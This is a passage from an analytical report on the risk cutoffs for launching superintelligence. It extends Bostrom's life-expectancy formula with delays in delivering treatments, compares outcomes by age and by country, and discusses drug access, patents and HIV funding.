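Suppose superintelligence either kills everyone at launch or produces treatments that reach people L years later. Until then, survivors face the old mortality hazard, m₀. Afterwards they face the new one, m₁. With pure time preference ρ, a survivor can expect this many discounted years:

V(L) = (1 − e^(−(m₀ + ρ)L)) / (m₀ + ρ) + e^(−(m₀ + ρ)L) / (m₁ + ρ)

The first term covers the lag and the second covers life after it. This is Bostrom's own formula for a delayed launch, except that the extinction risk comes at the start. Without superintelligence a person can expect 1/(m₀ + ρ) discounted years, so the risk cutoff for launching now instead of never is

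1 − [1 / (m₀ + ρ)] / V(L)

For a 20-year lag, a discount rate of 3 percent and Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, the calculation is:

- Years during the lag: (1 − e^(−1.1)) / 0.055 = 12.13
- Years after the lag: e^(−1.1) / 0.0307 = 10.84
- Risk cutoff: 1 − 18.18/22.97 = 21 percent

| Lag | Survivors of the launch still alive when treatment arrives | Cutoff for 1,400 years, no discounting | Cutoff for 1,400 years, 3% discounting | Cutoff for 60 years, 3% discounting |
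|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 44% | 15% |
| 10 years | 78% | 96% | 31% | 9% |
| 20 years | 61% | 95% | 21% | 6% |
| 40 years | 37% | 93% | 8% | 2% |

All entries with a lag are this report's own calculations. Without discounting, the lag hardly matters, because even a 37 percent chance of living another 1,400 years far outweighs the 40 years people have now. With discounting, a 20-year lag halves the cutoff. Twenty years is not a pessimistic assumption by past standards. In a poor country, approval takes ten years and it takes another nine for the first quarter of drugs to go on sale. That makes 19 years, not counting discovery or the spread from the first pharmacies to most patients. In a rich country, the same two stages take 12 years.

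A lag between AI's launch and the arrival of its medical benefits is also a reason to wait longer before launching. Many people would not live to receive the benefits anyway, so postponing them does less harm and more safety research becomes worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait at a 3 percent discount rate rises from 11.3 years with no lag to 18.5 years with a 20-year lag and 27.5 years with a 40-year lag (own calculations).

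Jones's results are less sensitive to delay. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth from the start, delaying the halving of mortality by 20 years lowers his cutoff from 29 to 23 percent, and delaying it by 40 years lowers the cutoff to 18 percent (own calculations). His planner also counts people born later, who would benefit even if most people alive at the launch did not.

### Who would live long enough to benefit?

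A constant hazard means the same risk of death at every age, so to show the differences between young and old, the next table uses the earlier American mortality curve, on which that risk rises by 9 percent with each year of age. The treatment again gives everyone it reaches a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and the discount rate is 3 percent.

| Age at launch | Chance of surviving a 20-year lag | Cutoff, no lag | Cutoff, 10-year lag | Cutoff, 20-year lag | Cutoff, 40-year lag |
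|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 92% | 30% | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| 55 | 74% | 46% | 42% | 34% | 6% |
| 70 | 31% | 64% | 53% | 29% | Under 0.1% |

We calculated all the entries ourselves. If treatment arrives immediately, a 70-year-old should accept about twice the risk that a 40-year-old should. With a 20-year lag, they should accept nearly the same risk. With a 40-year lag, the 70-year-old would be risking the rest of their life for a treatment they would almost certainly die before receiving. Bostrom's argument that old people should prefer an early launch therefore depends on fast access to treatment. Governments could shorten the wait for older people by treating them first, as many did with Covid vaccines, but only once a treatment existed.

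The same conflict can arise between countries. Suppose treatments reach people in rich countries after 10 years and people in poor countries after 30, and both groups would otherwise live another 40 years. At 3 percent discounting, the cutoff is 31 percent for the first group and 13 percent for the second (own calculations). A launch with a 20 percent risk of extinction would then be worth the risk for people in rich countries but not for those in poor ones, although both would face the same danger. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he sets such questions aside in his paper.

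The world's poor may have more to gain from a cure than people in rich countries, but historically they have also waited longest, which weakens the case for developing AI quickly for their sake. Within a country, people who can't pay or who live far from a clinic may also wait longer.

### Could AI also speed up delivery?

Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could help distribute medical advances as well as discover them. It could improve supply logistics and the models that guide campaigns against disease. Better treatments can also be easier to deliver. A one-time malaria vaccine is simpler to distribute than a drug people need after every infection, and releasing mosquitoes that can't carry a disease would avoid treating millions of people one by one. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He is less confident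 about spreading the benefits than about inventing new technologies, because human institutions constrain distribution more.

If half the world's people received treatment after 10 years and the other half after 40, the cutoff at 3 percent discounting would be 21 percent, the same as if everyone waited 20 years (own calculation). Even on Amodei's hopeful estimate, the cutoff therefore depends a good deal on how long the second half waits.

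Lenacapavir supports part of his argument, since most people prefer two injections a year to a daily pill. But its convenience did not create clinics or replace lost funding. A treatment for aging would probably be harder to deliver than a vaccine, because nearly everyone would need it, perhaps repeatedly, and mosquitoes could not spread it.

Bostrom's doubts about trials and scale-up are about AI short of superintelligence. In his formulas, mortality drops as soon as superintelligence is launched, with no delay for either. He could answer that superintelligence would also build factories and run supply chains far faster than people do. That is possible, but governments would still have to approve the treatments, and patients would have to trust them.

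Government policy affects how soon new drugs reach a country. A company often has to run local trials, set up distribution and inform doctors before it can sell a drug there, and it won't do so unless it expects to recover the cost. Cockburn and colleagues estimate that long patents on drugs, compared with none, shorten launch delays by about 55 percent. They estimate that strict price controls lengthen delays by about 25 percent, or by more than 80 percent with a method that accounts for how countries choose their policies. Both effects are as large in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones. Drugs also arrived sooner in countries with a national list of medicines that the public health system could supply. Most countries have since adopted similar patent rules, so differences in patents probably explain less of the delay today.

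A drug that goes on sale quickly still saves few lives if few people can afford it, as the early years of HIV treatment showed, so these results alone don't justify strong patents and high prices for AI's medicines. The evidence on whether patents limit access is mixed, since a 2014 study by Kyle and Qian that Cockburn and colleagues cite found that patented drugs cost only modestly more and sold in larger quantities. Gilead gave up royalties on lenacapavir in 120 countries, while donors financed much of the early supply. Companies need some assurance that someone will cover the cost of entering a poor country, and either patents or donors can provide it.

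Donors can also stop paying. In western and central Africa, 90 percent of HIV treatment funding came from abroad in 2024, compared with 38 percent in eastern and southern Africa. A treatment that people must keep taking would leave patients in countries that rely on donors dependent on foreign budgets for life.

### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Drugs that have existed for decades could prevent most AIDS deaths, and existing medicine could prevent many other deaths in poor countries. Bostrom's formula nevertheless counts preventing these deaths as a benefit of superintelligence. It starts from the world's present life expectancy and ends with the mortality of healthy young adults in rich countries, so part of the gain comes from giving poor countries the health care that rich countries already have.

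Suppose people in a poor country have 30 years left on average but would have 40 with medicines that already exist, and superintelligence would raise this to 60. The undiscounted cutoff is 1 − 30/60, or 50 percent, if the baseline is the 30 years they have now, and 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, if it is the 40 years they could have with existing medicines (own calculations). With a life of 1,400 years the two cutoffs would be almost the same, so the choice of baseline matters mainly when the gains are modest.

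The right comparison is with what would happen without AI. If the existing medicines would never arrive otherwise, and AI would deliver them, the modeler can fairly credit AI with those ten years. But the modeler then has to explain how AI would remove the obstacles that now keep cheap drugs from patients. One plausible way is by making poor countries richer. In that case, lives would be saved gradually as incomes rose, not on the day of the launch.

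For HIV, the alternative to accepting a risk of extinction is fairly cheap. Low- and middle-income countries had $17.6 billion for their HIV programs in 2025, and UNAIDS estimates they will need $21.9 billion a year by 2030. Donors could close that $4.3 billion gap.
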